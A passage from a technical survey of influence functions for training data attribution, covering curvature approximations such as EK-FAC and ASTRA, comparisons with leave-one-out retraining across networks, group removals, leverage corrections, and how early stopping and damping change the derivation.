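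TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, applies a single random matrix to the whole gradient. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, compressing the gradient to 4,096 numbers would take a matrix with 69 billion entries. LoGra compresses a and δ separately to 64 numbers each, which also gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. Its two matrices have only 262,144 entries each, and it doesn't need to build the full gradient. The directions it keeps can be random, or they can be the leading eigenvectors of A and S, computed from the data.

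TrackStar, designed for language-model pretraining, also compresses the gradients but estimates the curvature from both training and query gradients. It rescales the gradients using the squared-gradient averages that the Adam optimiser keeps during training, then gives them all the same length. This stops a few examples with very large gradients from dominating the ranking, but it also removes information about how much each example matters, so the scores can no longer estimate the size of a leave-one-out effect.

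The simplest method, gradient similarity, replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and scores an example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's. An influence function with very heavy damping gives the same ranking, because λ is then much larger than every curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues compared gradient similarity, K-FAC and TrackStar on language models they trained with and without particular kinds of text. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest at finding the relevant text. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts.

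Influence scores can amount to gradient similarity when the curvature is estimated from too few examples, and a small numerical error in the solver does not rule this out. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* also tested a low-rank curvature matrix built from a small group of training examples. The damped inverse was close to a multiple of the identity outside the span of those examples' gradients, even though the solver computed it accurately.

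Heo and colleagues tested how much compressing gradients reduces accuracy on GPT-2, where each uncompressed gradient takes up 162 megabytes. Their method, EOGP, keeps the steepest EK-FAC directions, finds the combinations of them in which the training gradients vary most, and stores only a plus or minus sign for each combination, with one shared scale per layer. EOGP had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) at 96 kilobytes per example than LoGra and two other compression methods had at 1,536 kilobytes. At 384 kilobytes, its LDS came close to that of K-FAC with uncompressed gradients.

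Retraining tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so the evaluation measured agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC instead. The evidence for this substitute comes from GPT-2, where agreement on the top 20 examples had a correlation of 0.95 with the LDS across 28 configurations. But the substitute treats EK-FAC's results as correct, so it cannot detect errors in EK-FAC itself.

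### Using EK-FAC to speed up the solver

Running EK-FAC for longer does not improve its answer, because the errors come from its assumptions. The Neumann series has no such limit but converges slowly. ASTRA, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines them. If P is the EK-FAC matrix and g is the query gradient, each step is

s ← s + α(P + λI)⁻¹(g − (G + λI)s)

where a random batch of examples supplies the estimate of G. The bracket on the right is the remaining error, and the EK-FAC inverse turns it into a correction. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer, so any further progress is an improvement on what EK-FAC gives by itself.

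The steps converge quickly because EK-FAC cancels most of the differences in curvature. Suppose the true curvatures are 100 and 0.01, and EK-FAC estimates them as 50 and 0.02. Dividing by the estimates leaves curvatures of 2 and 0.5, a ratio of 4 instead of 10,000. Ignoring damping and noise, recovering 90% of the flat component from zero then takes about eight or nine steps with α = 0.5, compared with about 23,000 for the plain series in the earlier example. Real networks are harder because the EK-FAC eigenvectors are also wrong, but ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps in Wang and colleagues' tests. The same step size, 0.01, worked in all four settings where they compared the solvers.

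Experiments compared the accuracy of ASTRA and EK-FAC on regression tasks, image classifiers and GPT-2, using 100 random halves of the training data per task. Computing the reference values for GPT-2 alone required fine-tuning 1,000 models. ASTRA was more accurate than EK-FAC in almost every setting, with a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of around 0.5 in many of them. Both methods used the same damping, so the improvement came from solving the same equation more accurately.

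Ensembling, which means training several models with different random seeds and averaging their scores, often raised the LDS to about 0.6. Averaging reduces the effect of any one run, but each model needs its own training run, curvature estimate and gradients. Ensembling helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues suggest that the error comes mainly from the inverse in some settings and from an assumption such as a unique minimum in others, where averaging can reduce it.

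The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where the LDS was 0.25 for EK-FAC and 0.6 for ensembled ASTRA. Averaging over models may account for part of that difference. EK-FAC's inverse is probably also poor here, because a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, and EK-FAC assumes that the slopes at different positions are uncorrelated and have the same statistics.

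### Why flat directions matter

Wang and colleagues used the EK-FAC eigenvectors to define five nested sets of directions, with curvatures above 0.1, 0.01 and so on down to 0.00001. They computed the LDS from the part of the solution within each set and found that accurate scores depend on the flat directions. Like the plain Neumann series, ASTRA converged more slowly in the flatter directions, but its lag was much smaller.

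The experiment explains why stopping the plain series early is harmful, because stopping after J steps adds damping of approximately 1/(αJ). With α = 0.01 and J = 1,000, the added damping is 0.1, which is ten times the curvature of a direction with σ = 0.01.

Heo and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since EOGP discards the flattest directions and still predicts retraining better than other compression methods. Damping may explain the difference. The mean squared gradient component along a direction is roughly its curvature σ, so with damping λ that direction typically contributes about σ/(σ + λ) to a score. Without damping, a flat direction contributes about as much as a steep one, and a large network has far more flat directions. When λ is much larger than σ, the direction contributes almost nothing. Wang and colleagues used λ = 0.0001 in this experiment, whereas Heo and colleagues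 set λ in each layer to a tenth of the layer's average curvature. Heo and colleagues' damping had therefore already suppressed the flattest directions before compression removed them.

### How much of the inaccuracy comes from the inverse

Influence functions can perform badly because of the formula itself or because of how it is computed. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) blamed both, citing errors in the inverse, uncertain convergence, and a weak link between parameter changes and behaviour. The ASTRA results show that part of the inaccuracy did come from the inverse. They cannot show how much accuracy is lost by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, because ASTRA also makes that replacement.

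Hong and colleagues tested every stage of approximation on networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels and retrained about 5,000 times per setting. More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian scored about as high as the Gauss-Newton Hessian or higher, and the Gauss-Newton Hessian with separate layers came third, ahead of EK-FAC and then K-FAC. The table shows how much each of the four stages contributed to the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC, for a network with eight layers.

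| Approximation added | 10 passes through the data | 100 passes | 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of the exact Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Separate layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Kronecker eigenvectors (EK-FAC) | −2% (a gain) | 30% | 9% |
| Uncorrected eigenvalues (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

After 10 passes, most of the lost accuracy came from the Gauss-Newton substitution, even though it accounted for less than 4% of the numerical error in the inverse. This fits the theory that R matters most while predictions are still poor, so this standard shortcut is least reliable for networks that stop training early. The percentages are shares of a total that shrank as training continued, and near convergence all five versions had similar scores. Hong and colleagues also discarded every direction with a curvature between −0.0001 and 0.0001 instead of using damping. That cutoff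 may affect the comparison because it can remove different numbers of directions from different matrices.

The evidence on whether the eigenvalue correction helps in larger models is mixed. EK-FAC was the most accurate of the uncompressed methods in Heo and colleagues' retraining tests on GPT-2. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the correction and used plain K-FAC, but their experiment differed in two ways that could hide a benefit. They applied K-FAC to compressed gradients, and they measured whether it retrieved relevant text instead of whether it predicted the results of retraining.

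Even with a better approximation of the inverse Hessian, influence estimates remain inaccurate in some settings. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods against 400 retrained models, using GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. TrackStar had an LDS of 0.18 and EK-FAC 0.26. SOURCE, which uses approximate curvature from several points in the training run, reached 0.39, and MAGIC, which differentiates through every training step, reached 0.98. MAGIC needs no inverse Hessian and does not assume that training converged.

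## How well the predictions match retraining in deep networks

The correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects depends on the experiment as well as on the influence function. The researcher chooses the query, the training examples to remove, and whether to retrain from scratch, starting with random parameters, or to continue from the trained weights θ̂ without the removed example. Continuing from θ̂ takes much less computation because it usually runs for a small fraction of the original number of steps. Most early tests on neural networks retrained this way and removed only the examples with the largest influence scores.

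### The first test on a neural network

Koh and Liang found that the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely for logistic regression. They then tried a convolutional network that broke two of the formula's assumptions. With 2,616 parameters and a tenth of the MNIST digits as training data, the network was small enough to retrain repeatedly. It had not converged after 500,000 steps. Another 500,000 steps, each using the whole training set instead of a batch of 500 images, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian also had negative eigenvalues, so Koh and Liang added damping of 0.01.

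One study removed each of the 100 most influential training images for one query in turn, and retrained from the trained weights for 30,000 steps each time. The Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss on the query was 0.86. The formula can therefore still work when a network is near a minimum but not at one. But the study tested only one very small network, and only the most influential images.

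The same paper describes a failure in a simpler model, a linear support vector machine. Its hinge loss consists of two straight lines, so the second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink and doesn't indicate how close an example is to it. The influence function considerably overestimated the effects of removing examples until Koh and Liang smoothed the loss. Many networks contain ReLU units, which have a similar kink, so kinks were a plausible source of error in deep learning too.

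### From Iris to ImageNet

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the result held for larger networks. They began with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, and a network with one hidden layer of five units. The network had about 40 parameters, so they could invert the exact Hessian. They trained it on the full dataset for 60,000 steps, then continued from those weights for 7,500 steps after each removal. They compared the predictions with retraining for the top 16.6% of the training examples, using the test flower with the highest loss as the query.

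With weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the retraining results was 0.97. Without it, the correlation was 0.508, and the Hessian could be inverted only after adding damping of 0.001. Weight decay and damping both add a constant to the curvature in every direction. But damping changes only the estimate, while weight decay also changes the loss that retraining minimises, so the prediction and the retraining still use the same loss.

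Accuracy also fell as the network grew. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers lowered it too, and beyond five layers the predicted sizes of the parameter changes were especially inaccurate. The decline was the same in networks with smooth tanh units as in ReLU networks, so the kink in the ReLU function was not the main cause. Approximating the inverse Hessian was not the main cause either, since replacing the exact Hessian with stochastic estimation lowered the correlation only slightly, though by more in deeper networks.

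Basu and colleagues then repeated the digit experiment with a network of about 2,600 parameters. For the 100 most influential training images, the correlations were high, in line with the earlier result. They were much lower for 100 images at the 30th percentile of influence scores. Those images have small, similar scores, so a small error can change their order. Even for the most influential images, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for every query, but for this network a weight decay above 0.01 also reduced accuracy.

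For standard image classifiers, they used two queries per network, the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They removed each of the 40 most influential training images in turn and retrained from the trained weights for 6% of the original steps. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations. LeNet has 44,000 parameters, and ResNet-50 has hundreds of times as many.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no weight decay |
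|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Each correlation comes from only 40 removals and one query. If the 40 images were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.22 would run from about −0.1 to 0.5. Differences between neighbouring rows could therefore be due to chance, but the fall from 0.87 to 0.22 on MNIST is too large for that. A test with eight queries of varied difficulty gave a similar contrast, with a Spearman correlation of 0.78 for the small digit network and 0.11 for ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100.

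The largest experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 25.5 million parameters and 1.2 million training images. Basu and colleagues picked two test images at random, a kit fox with a loss of 2.634 and a gila monster with a loss of 0.081. For each, they removed the 50 most influential training images one at a time and retrained from the trained weights for two epochs (passes through the data), about 5% of the original training time. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between the predictions and the retraining results were below 0.15 for both test images.

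They also continued training for two epochs on all the data. The loss on one query fell by 0.679, and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The large fall must have been on the fox, because the gila monster's loss was too small to fall that far. The share of images whose correct class was among the network's top five guesses barely changed, rising from 92.302% to 92.336%. Removing one image out of 1.2 million is unlikely to change a loss by 0.679, so the measured effects of removal may have come mostly from the further training.

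A shift that was the same in all 50 retrainings would add a constant to every actual effect, which would leave the correlation unchanged. The correlation would fall if the shift varied between retrainings by more than the effects themselves. Basu and colleagues found high variability among the retrained models, so we cannot tell from the low ImageNet correlations how much of the error was in the predictions and how much in the retraining.

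They also measured the size of the gradient to see whether the network had converged. It averaged 20.18, compared with 15.89 for a standard pretrained ResNet-50, so this network was not unusual. But these figures overstate the leftover gradient because they are averages over batches of 128 images. Individual gradients cancel only over the whole training set, so batch gradients are nonzero even at an exact minimum.

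### Does curvature explain the decline?

Basu and colleagues suggested that deeper networks have sharper curvature, which makes the first-order approximation less accurate. On Iris, as depth increased, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose and the correlation between the predictions and retraining fell. In one deeper network, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 substantially reduced the curvature and increased the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

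The estimated parameter change is inaccurate when the Hessian changes as the parameters move, or when removing the example also removes a large share of the curvature. High curvature alone does not cause this error, because a quadratic loss has an exactly linear gradient no matter how high its curvature is.

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, derived bounds on both errors for convex models. The bound on the first error grows with how fast the Hessian changes and shrinks with the cube of the smallest curvature, including weight decay, so it is loosest when the loss has flat directions. The second error can grow with the ratio of the largest curvature to the weight decay, as the explanation requires. But it gets that large only if the removed examples supply all the curvature in the direction of largest curvature, which is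 unlikely for one image out of 50,000.

The CIFAR-10 results do not fit the explanation well either. If weight decay helps by limiting curvature, removing it should make the influence predictions less accurate. Removing it lowered the correlation from 0.69 to 0.09 for LeNet, but raised it from 0.63 to 0.73 for VGG13 and from 0.42 to 0.69 for ResNet-18.

Every architecture tested on both datasets had a higher correlation on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST for its highest-loss query. Basu and colleagues attributed this to less over-parameterisation on CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and MNIST has 60,000, so the number of parameters per example is no lower. The explanation works only if over-parameterisation is measured relative to the difficulty of the task. Alternatively, harder images may leave larger gradients, whose effects are easier to detect above the noise of retraining. Basu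 and colleagues said that precise reasons for the differences were hard to establish.

### A dispute over the test itself

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. The largest eigenvalue again rose with width and depth, but neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the Spearman correlation. They concluded that the earlier trend came from too few repetitions and that rising curvature was not harming the estimates.

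Unlike the original experiment, theirs retrained only the last layer and computed influence only for that layer's parameters, which could hide an effect of depth. Retraining the last layer of a classifier amounts to logistic regression on fixed features, which is a convex problem however deep the network is. The result therefore casts doubt on the link between the largest curvature and accuracy, but it cannot show that the estimates remain accurate when the hidden layers also change.

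Epifano and colleagues also found that predictions matched retraining much less closely on larger networks. They tested a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on the 40 most influential training images, repeating each experiment 10 times. Predictions correlated significantly with retraining results only for the small network on MNIST. The researchers argued that the test, rather than the influence function, could be at fault.

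Their first objection was to Spearman correlation. Two of their networks scored about 0.85, but in one the predicted and actual changes followed the same pattern apart from their scale, and in the other they differed widely. This is a fair objection to using a rank correlation to judge the size of an effect. But it cannot explain the low scores on large networks, because a correlation near zero means that even the order is wrong.

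The second objection was to retraining from the trained weights. The query loss settled smoothly during retraining on Iris, but on MNIST it jumped sharply, which Epifano and colleagues took as a sign that the network had left its original minimum. Each example also makes up a much smaller share of a large dataset, about 1/60,000 of MNIST compared with 1/150 of Iris, so the effect of removing one is harder to separate from such jumps.

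Basu and colleagues had already compared the two kinds of retraining and found small differences in the parameters and similar correlations. But the comparison is inconclusive because both kinds of retraining can be noisy. Epifano and colleagues acknowledged that they had not found where the test procedures fail.

In 2022, Bae, Ng and colleagues separated the error into five parts, two of which Wang and colleagues name as large: the difference between the two kinds of retraining, and the failure to converge. Noise also matters. In 2025, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* found that a method that differentiates through the training steps had a leave-one-out correlation near zero with single runs, but close to 0.9 when averaging over hundreds of random seeds.

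Noise in retraining explains only part of the mismatch. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (2025) compared several methods with actual leave-one-out retraining after 20 epochs. Influence functions had a Pearson correlation of 0.33 with a form of stochastic gradient descent and 0.36 with a form of Adam. EK-FAC had correlations of 0.35 and 0.39. Three methods that use information from the training run reached between 0.63 and 0.75 on the same test, which they could not have done if noise were the only obstacle.

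### Convex models with many parameters

Logistic regression with weight decay has a unique minimum, and ordinary software can reach it almost exactly. If influence functions make large errors on such a model, the cause must be something other than early stopping or multiple minima. In their work on rescaled influence functions, Rubinstein and Hopkins identify one such cause. When a model has about as many parameters as training examples, a single example can supply much of the curvature in its own direction.

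As with the four numbers, the correct shift in the parameters is about 1/(1 − h) times the estimate, where the leverage h is that share. The difference is negligible at h = 0.01, but the estimate is only half the correct shift at h = 0.5 and a tenth of it at h = 0.9. The datasets in the experiments ranged from many examples per feature to fewer than one.

| Dataset | Task | Features | Training examples |
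|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Positive or negative film reviews | 512 | 40,000 |
| CatDog | Cats or dogs | 2,048 | 9,600 |
| ESC-50 | Natural or artificial sounds | 512 | 1,600 |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 3,294 | 4,137 |
| DogFish | Dogs or fish | 2,048 | 1,800 |

Rubinstein and Hopkins trained on progressively smaller samples of IMDB to isolate the effect of the ratio. The plain and rescaled estimates agreed when examples greatly outnumbered features. As the sample shrank, the plain estimate got worse, while the rescaled one stayed much closer to the refitting results.

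In tests with different amounts of weight decay on DogFish, the plain influence function was accurate only when the weight decay was strong. Weight decay adds curvature that remains when an example is removed, so it lowers the leverage of every example. This may also partly explain why weight decay helped so much in the small Iris network.

Underestimation matters because the most harmful examples can have high leverage. In one test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added a test image of a car, labeled "truck", to the training data. The influence function underestimated how much removing this mislabeled copy would change the prediction for the image, while the rescaled version came much closer.

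If every example has similar leverage, the correction multiplies all the scores by about the same factor and keeps their order. This explains why influence functions often rank removals well while underestimating their effects. The ranking can be wrong when leverages differ. On CatDog, different ways of choosing which images to remove produced different correction factors, and the plain influence function ranked the removals wrongly even though the model was convex and had converged.

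Rescaling still requires the inverse Hessian, and Rubinstein and Hopkins tested it only on logistic regression, so it is not a ready fix for large networks.

### Removing groups of examples

Many practical questions concern groups of training examples, such as all the data from one supplier. The standard influence estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores. Koh and colleagues tested this sum on five logistic regression tasks, using 1,700 groups per task that each contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They chose many groups of similar or highly influential examples, because removing these should change the model most. The Spearman correlation between the sum and the actual effect of retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the sum usually underestimated the effect, often by a large amount. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.86 for naturally occurring groups,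 each made up of the examples one crowdworker wrote for a language dataset.

The error grows because removing a group removes more curvature than removing any one member does. Suppose a linear classifier's training set contains identical copies of an example, each with leverage h. The summed influence of k copies on a prediction is k times the influence of one, whereas a Newton step for removing them divides that sum by 1 − kh. With h = 0.04, removing one copy changes the prediction by about 4% more than the influence function estimates. Removing 20 copies gives kh = 0.8, and the change is about five times the estimate. The influence function underestimates the change because each copy appears nearly redundant while the others remain.

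Rubinstein and Hopkins derived how the error scales when a random group of examples is removed in logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. For a model with p parameters and k of n training examples removed, the gap between the influence function's estimate and the more accurate Newton step is typically of order √(kp) · (k + p)/n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The parameter shift is of order √(kp)/n, so the relative error is of order (k + p)/n. It therefore grows with the number of parameters in the same way as with the number of removed examples. The proof assumes that k and p are well below √n, but Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar scaling for larger values.

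The high correlations on real data are not guaranteed. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which the influence function and the Newton step gave effects of opposite sign for some groups. They left open whether their results apply to neural networks.

Early results for networks were discouraging. Basu and colleagues found that estimates on Iris were accurate for small groups but poor for larger ones. For ResNet-18, the correlations across different group sizes ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 on MNIST and from 0.01 to 0.18 on CIFAR-100. They still recommended using groups to test influence functions on large models, because removing a group has a larger effect that is easier to distinguish from noise. However, the first-order approximation becomes less reliable as the group grows. ASTRA did much better even with half the data removed, reaching linear datamodeling scores of around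 0.5.

A sum also cannot represent interactions between examples. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a term for the curvature of the query loss:

estimated effect = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_qδ

where g is the query gradient, δ is the predicted parameter shift for the whole group, and H_q is the Hessian of the query loss. Expanding the second term gives a contribution from every pair of examples. Two examples that shift the parameters in similar ways have a positive interaction, so the formula no longer treats their effects as independent.

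This term corrects the error in the query loss but leaves the error in δ. In the four-number case, with a query of 1 and the data point 10 removed, it changes the estimate from −4.5 to −3.375. The true effect is −4, so the original estimate was closer, but only because its two errors partly cancelled. Across six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression to the convolutional network ResNet-9, adding the term still gave substantially higher rank correlations with retraining than the plain sum.

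Redundancy also matters when choosing new training data. The examples with the highest individual scores tend to resemble one another, so adding all of them helps less than the sum of their scores predicts. In the same paper, selecting instruction-tuning data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B by standard influence scores gave worse results than selecting it at random. Selecting with the interaction term gave better results than random selection, and the best results on five of seven tasks.

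## What early stopping does to the derivation

Engineers often stop training a network while its loss is still falling, either to save computation or to prevent overfitting, in which the network fits its training data more closely but does worse on new data. They can still compute an influence function at the parameters where training stopped, but one line of the derivation is false there, so the formula's result differs from the effect of removing an example in ways that depend on how training went.

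### The leftover gradient

Let θₛ be the parameters where training stopped, and let g be the leftover gradient ∇R(θₛ). (In earlier sections, g was the query gradient.) Setting the gradient of the reweighted loss to zero as before, but approximating it around θₛ, gives

g + ε∇L(z, θₛ) + (H + εH_z)Δ ≈ 0

Here Δ is the displacement from θₛ, and the leading term is the one that the original derivation dropped. Keeping it and solving to first order in ε gives

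Δ ≈ −H⁻¹g − εH⁻¹∇L(z, θₛ) + εH⁻¹H_zH⁻¹g

The middle term is the usual influence estimate. The term −H⁻¹g is a Newton step on the full training loss, towards the minimum that further training would approach. It does not contain z, so it is the same whether or not z is removed.

The last term corrects the derivative, and its meaning is easier to see after grouping the two terms that contain ε:

−εH⁻¹(∇L(z, θₛ) − H_zH⁻¹g)

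The bracket is a linear estimate of z's gradient after the Newton step. The correction therefore replaces z's gradient at the stopping point with its gradient at the minimum.

Koh and Liang derive the same Newton step in an appendix, then drop every term in which ε multiplies g. They point out that −H⁻¹g is the same for every training example, so it cannot change how the examples rank, but the terms they drop depend on z and can change the ranking. Their argument is for parameters close to a local minimum, where these terms are small, but a small gradient does not guarantee that the minimum is close. If g has a component of only 0.001 in a direction with curvature 0.0001, the Newton step in that direction has length 10.

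The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, whose mean is 4, illustrate the size of these terms. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes ten gradient steps with η = 0.1. Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the mean, so training stops at θ = 4(1 − 0.9¹⁰) = 2.605. The leftover gradient is −1.395, and a Newton step of +1.395 reaches the mean. The gradient for the data point 10 is −7.395 at the stopping point, and the correction changes it to −6, its value at the mean.

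In a larger dataset, the effect of removing one example is tiny compared with the Newton step. With 1,000 copies of each number, the mean is still 4, training still stops at 2.605, and the Newton step is still +1.395. But removing a single 10 now shifts the mean by only −0.0015. In 2022, Bae and colleagues described the same problem in networks whose training stopped early. When retraining continues from the trained weights, much of the change comes from the extra training rather than the missing example.

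Luo, Ren and Barber (2023), in *Iterative Approximate Cross-Validation*, tested a Newton step and a version of the infinitesimal jackknife, two standard estimates that keep the leftover gradient. They fitted logistic regressions with 20 features to 250 or 1,000 examples, and used each estimate to predict the parameters that the same number of training steps would reach without a given example. Early in training, both estimates had larger errors than the unchanged full-data parameters.

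### Why the implicit function theorem does not help

The implicit function theorem justifies treating the minimum as a smooth function of ε. It requires a starting point where the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero and the Hessian is invertible. At the stopped parameters, the gradient is not zero even for ε = 0, so the theorem does not apply.

If the number of steps is fixed, the stopped parameters still vary smoothly with ε, because each gradient step is a smooth function of the parameters and the weights. But the derivative depends on the initial parameters, the step size and the number of steps. For example, one step with η = 0.1 from θ = 2.450 ends at 2.605, the same value as the ten-step run from 0. Removing the data point 10 changes the result by −1.52 for the ten-step run but by −0.19 for the one-step run. The influence function gives −1.85 for both because it uses only the final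 parameters, and no other such formula could be right for both runs.

Early stopping also makes the result depend on the weight of the remaining examples. Dividing the loss by n − 1 instead of n leaves the minimum unchanged but makes every training step slightly longer. The change is −1.52 if each remaining example keeps its weight of 1/4, and −1.30 if the weights rise to 1/3. To first order, raising the weights adds the same amount to the effect of removing any example, so it affects the size and sometimes the sign of an effect but not the ranking of the examples.

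### Negative curvature reverses the sign

When training stops early, the loss can have negative curvature in some directions, which is impossible at a minimum. Suppose the curvature in one direction is −0.01, and the gradient of z has a component of 1 in that direction. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so z pushed the parameters down along this direction during training. Training without z for the same number of steps would leave them higher, but the influence function divides by −0.01 and predicts that removing z would change them by −100/n, a large move in the wrong direction.

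Influence functions get the sign wrong in directions of negative curvature. Multiplying the gradient by H⁻¹ gives the step to the point where the slope is zero, but in these directions that point is a local maximum, and gradient descent moves away from it. If such a direction dominates an influence score, a helpful training example will look harmful.

Damping corrects the sign only if it is larger than the magnitude of the most negative curvature. In this example, damping of 0.02 changes the prediction to +100/n, but damping of 0.005 changes it to −200/n, which is worse than no damping. The Gauss-Newton Hessian avoids the problem because it has no negative curvature. Neither method guarantees an estimate of the right size, which depends on how far training has progressed.

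### How a stopped run responds to a removal

The correct derivative for a stopped run comes from differentiating the training steps themselves. With additional weight ε on z, each step is

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η(∇R(θ_k) + ε∇L(z, θ_k))

Let D_k be the derivative of θ_k with respect to ε, at ε = 0. The starting parameters do not depend on ε, so D₀ = 0. If the training loss is quadratic, its Hessian is the same everywhere, and differentiating the step gives

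D_{k+1} = (I − ηH)D_k − η∇L(z, θ_k)

Now take one direction with curvature σ, and suppose that z's gradient has a constant component b in that direction throughout training. Each step adds −ηb to the derivative and multiplies what earlier steps contributed by 1 − ησ. After K steps, the contributions form a geometric series:

D_K = −ηb(1 + (1 − ησ) + … + (1 − ησ)^{K−1}) = −b · (1 − (1 − ησ)^K)/σ

Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the parameters move by b/n times

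(1 − (1 − ησ)^K)/σ

where the influence function has 1/σ. In a steep direction, (1 − ησ)^K is nearly zero and the two agree. In a very flat direction, nothing counteracts the contributions from earlier steps, so they simply add up and the response approaches ηK. The influence function has no such limit, because it assumes that training continues until even the flattest direction has settled.

With learning rate η = 0.1 and K = 100 steps, the stopped run's response and the influence function's estimate are both about 1 in a direction with curvature σ = 1. At σ = 0.001, the stopped run's response is 9.95, but the influence function gives 1,000. Networks have many such flat directions, so the overestimate can dominate an influence score.

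In a 2024 paper on unrolled differentiation, Bae and colleagues derive the same expression for a period of training in which the average curvature and gradients stay roughly constant. They base their attribution method, SOURCE, on this expression.

### Damping and truncated solvers

The response approaches 1/σ when σ is large and ηK when σ is small. A damped inverse with λ = 1/(ηK) has the same two limits:

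1/(σ + 1/(ηK))

For η = 0.1 and K = 100, this means damping of 0.1.

| Curvature σ | Influence function, 1/σ | Stopped run, 100 steps | Influence function with damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.34 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9.52 | 9.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.90 |
| −0.01 | −100 | 10.51 | 11.11 |

Work on early stopping as a form of regularisation gives a bound on the remaining error. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient descent from zero with ridge regression, which is least squares with weight decay. If gradient descent takes very small steps for a total training time t (the step size times the number of steps), it recovers a fraction 1 − e^(−σt) of the least-squares solution in a direction with curvature σ. Ridge regression with penalty λ recovers σ/(σ + λ). When λ = 1/t,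 the gradient descent fraction is between 1 and 1.2985 times the ridge fraction.

Dividing both fractions by σ turns them into the stopped response and the damped inverse. For small steps and non-negative curvature, damping of 1/(ηK) therefore gives between 77% and 100% of the correct response in every direction. The undamped formula can overestimate it by an arbitrarily large factor.

No single damping value is exact. Ali and colleagues also show that K steps of gradient descent from zero give precisely the solution of a penalised least-squares problem, but one with a different penalty in each direction:

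σ/((1 − ησ)^(−K) − 1)

In the case above, the damping needed to match early stopping is 0.0995 at σ = 0.001, 0.058 at σ = 0.1 and 0.00003 at σ = 1. A constant damping of 0.1 is much too large for the steep directions, but it lowers the estimate at σ = 1 by only 9% because the curvature there is ten times the damping.

Damping of 1/(ηK) fails when curvature is strongly negative. At σ = −0.1, the damped curvature is zero and the estimate is infinite, while the stopped run's response is 17. At σ = −0.2, the estimate is −10 and the response is +31. This damping is safe only with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, or when no curvature comes close to −1/(ηK). Even the Gauss-Newton version cannot reproduce the response of 31, because this damping limits its estimate to at most ηK, which is 10 here.

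Stopping the solver early has the same effect as stopping training early. After J steps of size α, the Neumann series follows the response formula, with α in place of η and J in place of K. According to *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022), the truncated series gives the same result as differentiating through the same number of gradient steps when the loss is quadratic. For other losses, the results match only if the gradient is already zero at the current parameters.

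An unfinished solve can therefore be more accurate than a finished one for a model that stopped early, provided that αJ is close to ηK. Wang and colleagues show that truncation adds damping of about 1/(αJ) on top of any explicit damping λ. Suppose training took 10,000 steps with η = 0.01, so the appropriate damping is 0.01. A solver that takes 5,000 steps with α = 0.001 adds damping of 0.2, which is 20 times too much even with λ = 0.

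Conversely, an efficient solver can converge in directions where training has not. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) compares the two near a minimum. The error from differentiating through only K training steps shrinks in proportion to (1 − 1/κ)^K, where κ is the condition number, while the error of K conjugate gradient steps shrinks in proportion to (1 − 1/√κ)^K. For κ = 1,000, the first factor falls to 1% after about 4,600 training steps, and the second after about 140 solver steps. Conjugate gradients thus give the response of a fully trained model rather than that of the early-stopped model the engineer has.

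### The four numbers after ten steps

In the four-number example, we can calculate each version of the effect of removing the data point 10 exactly.

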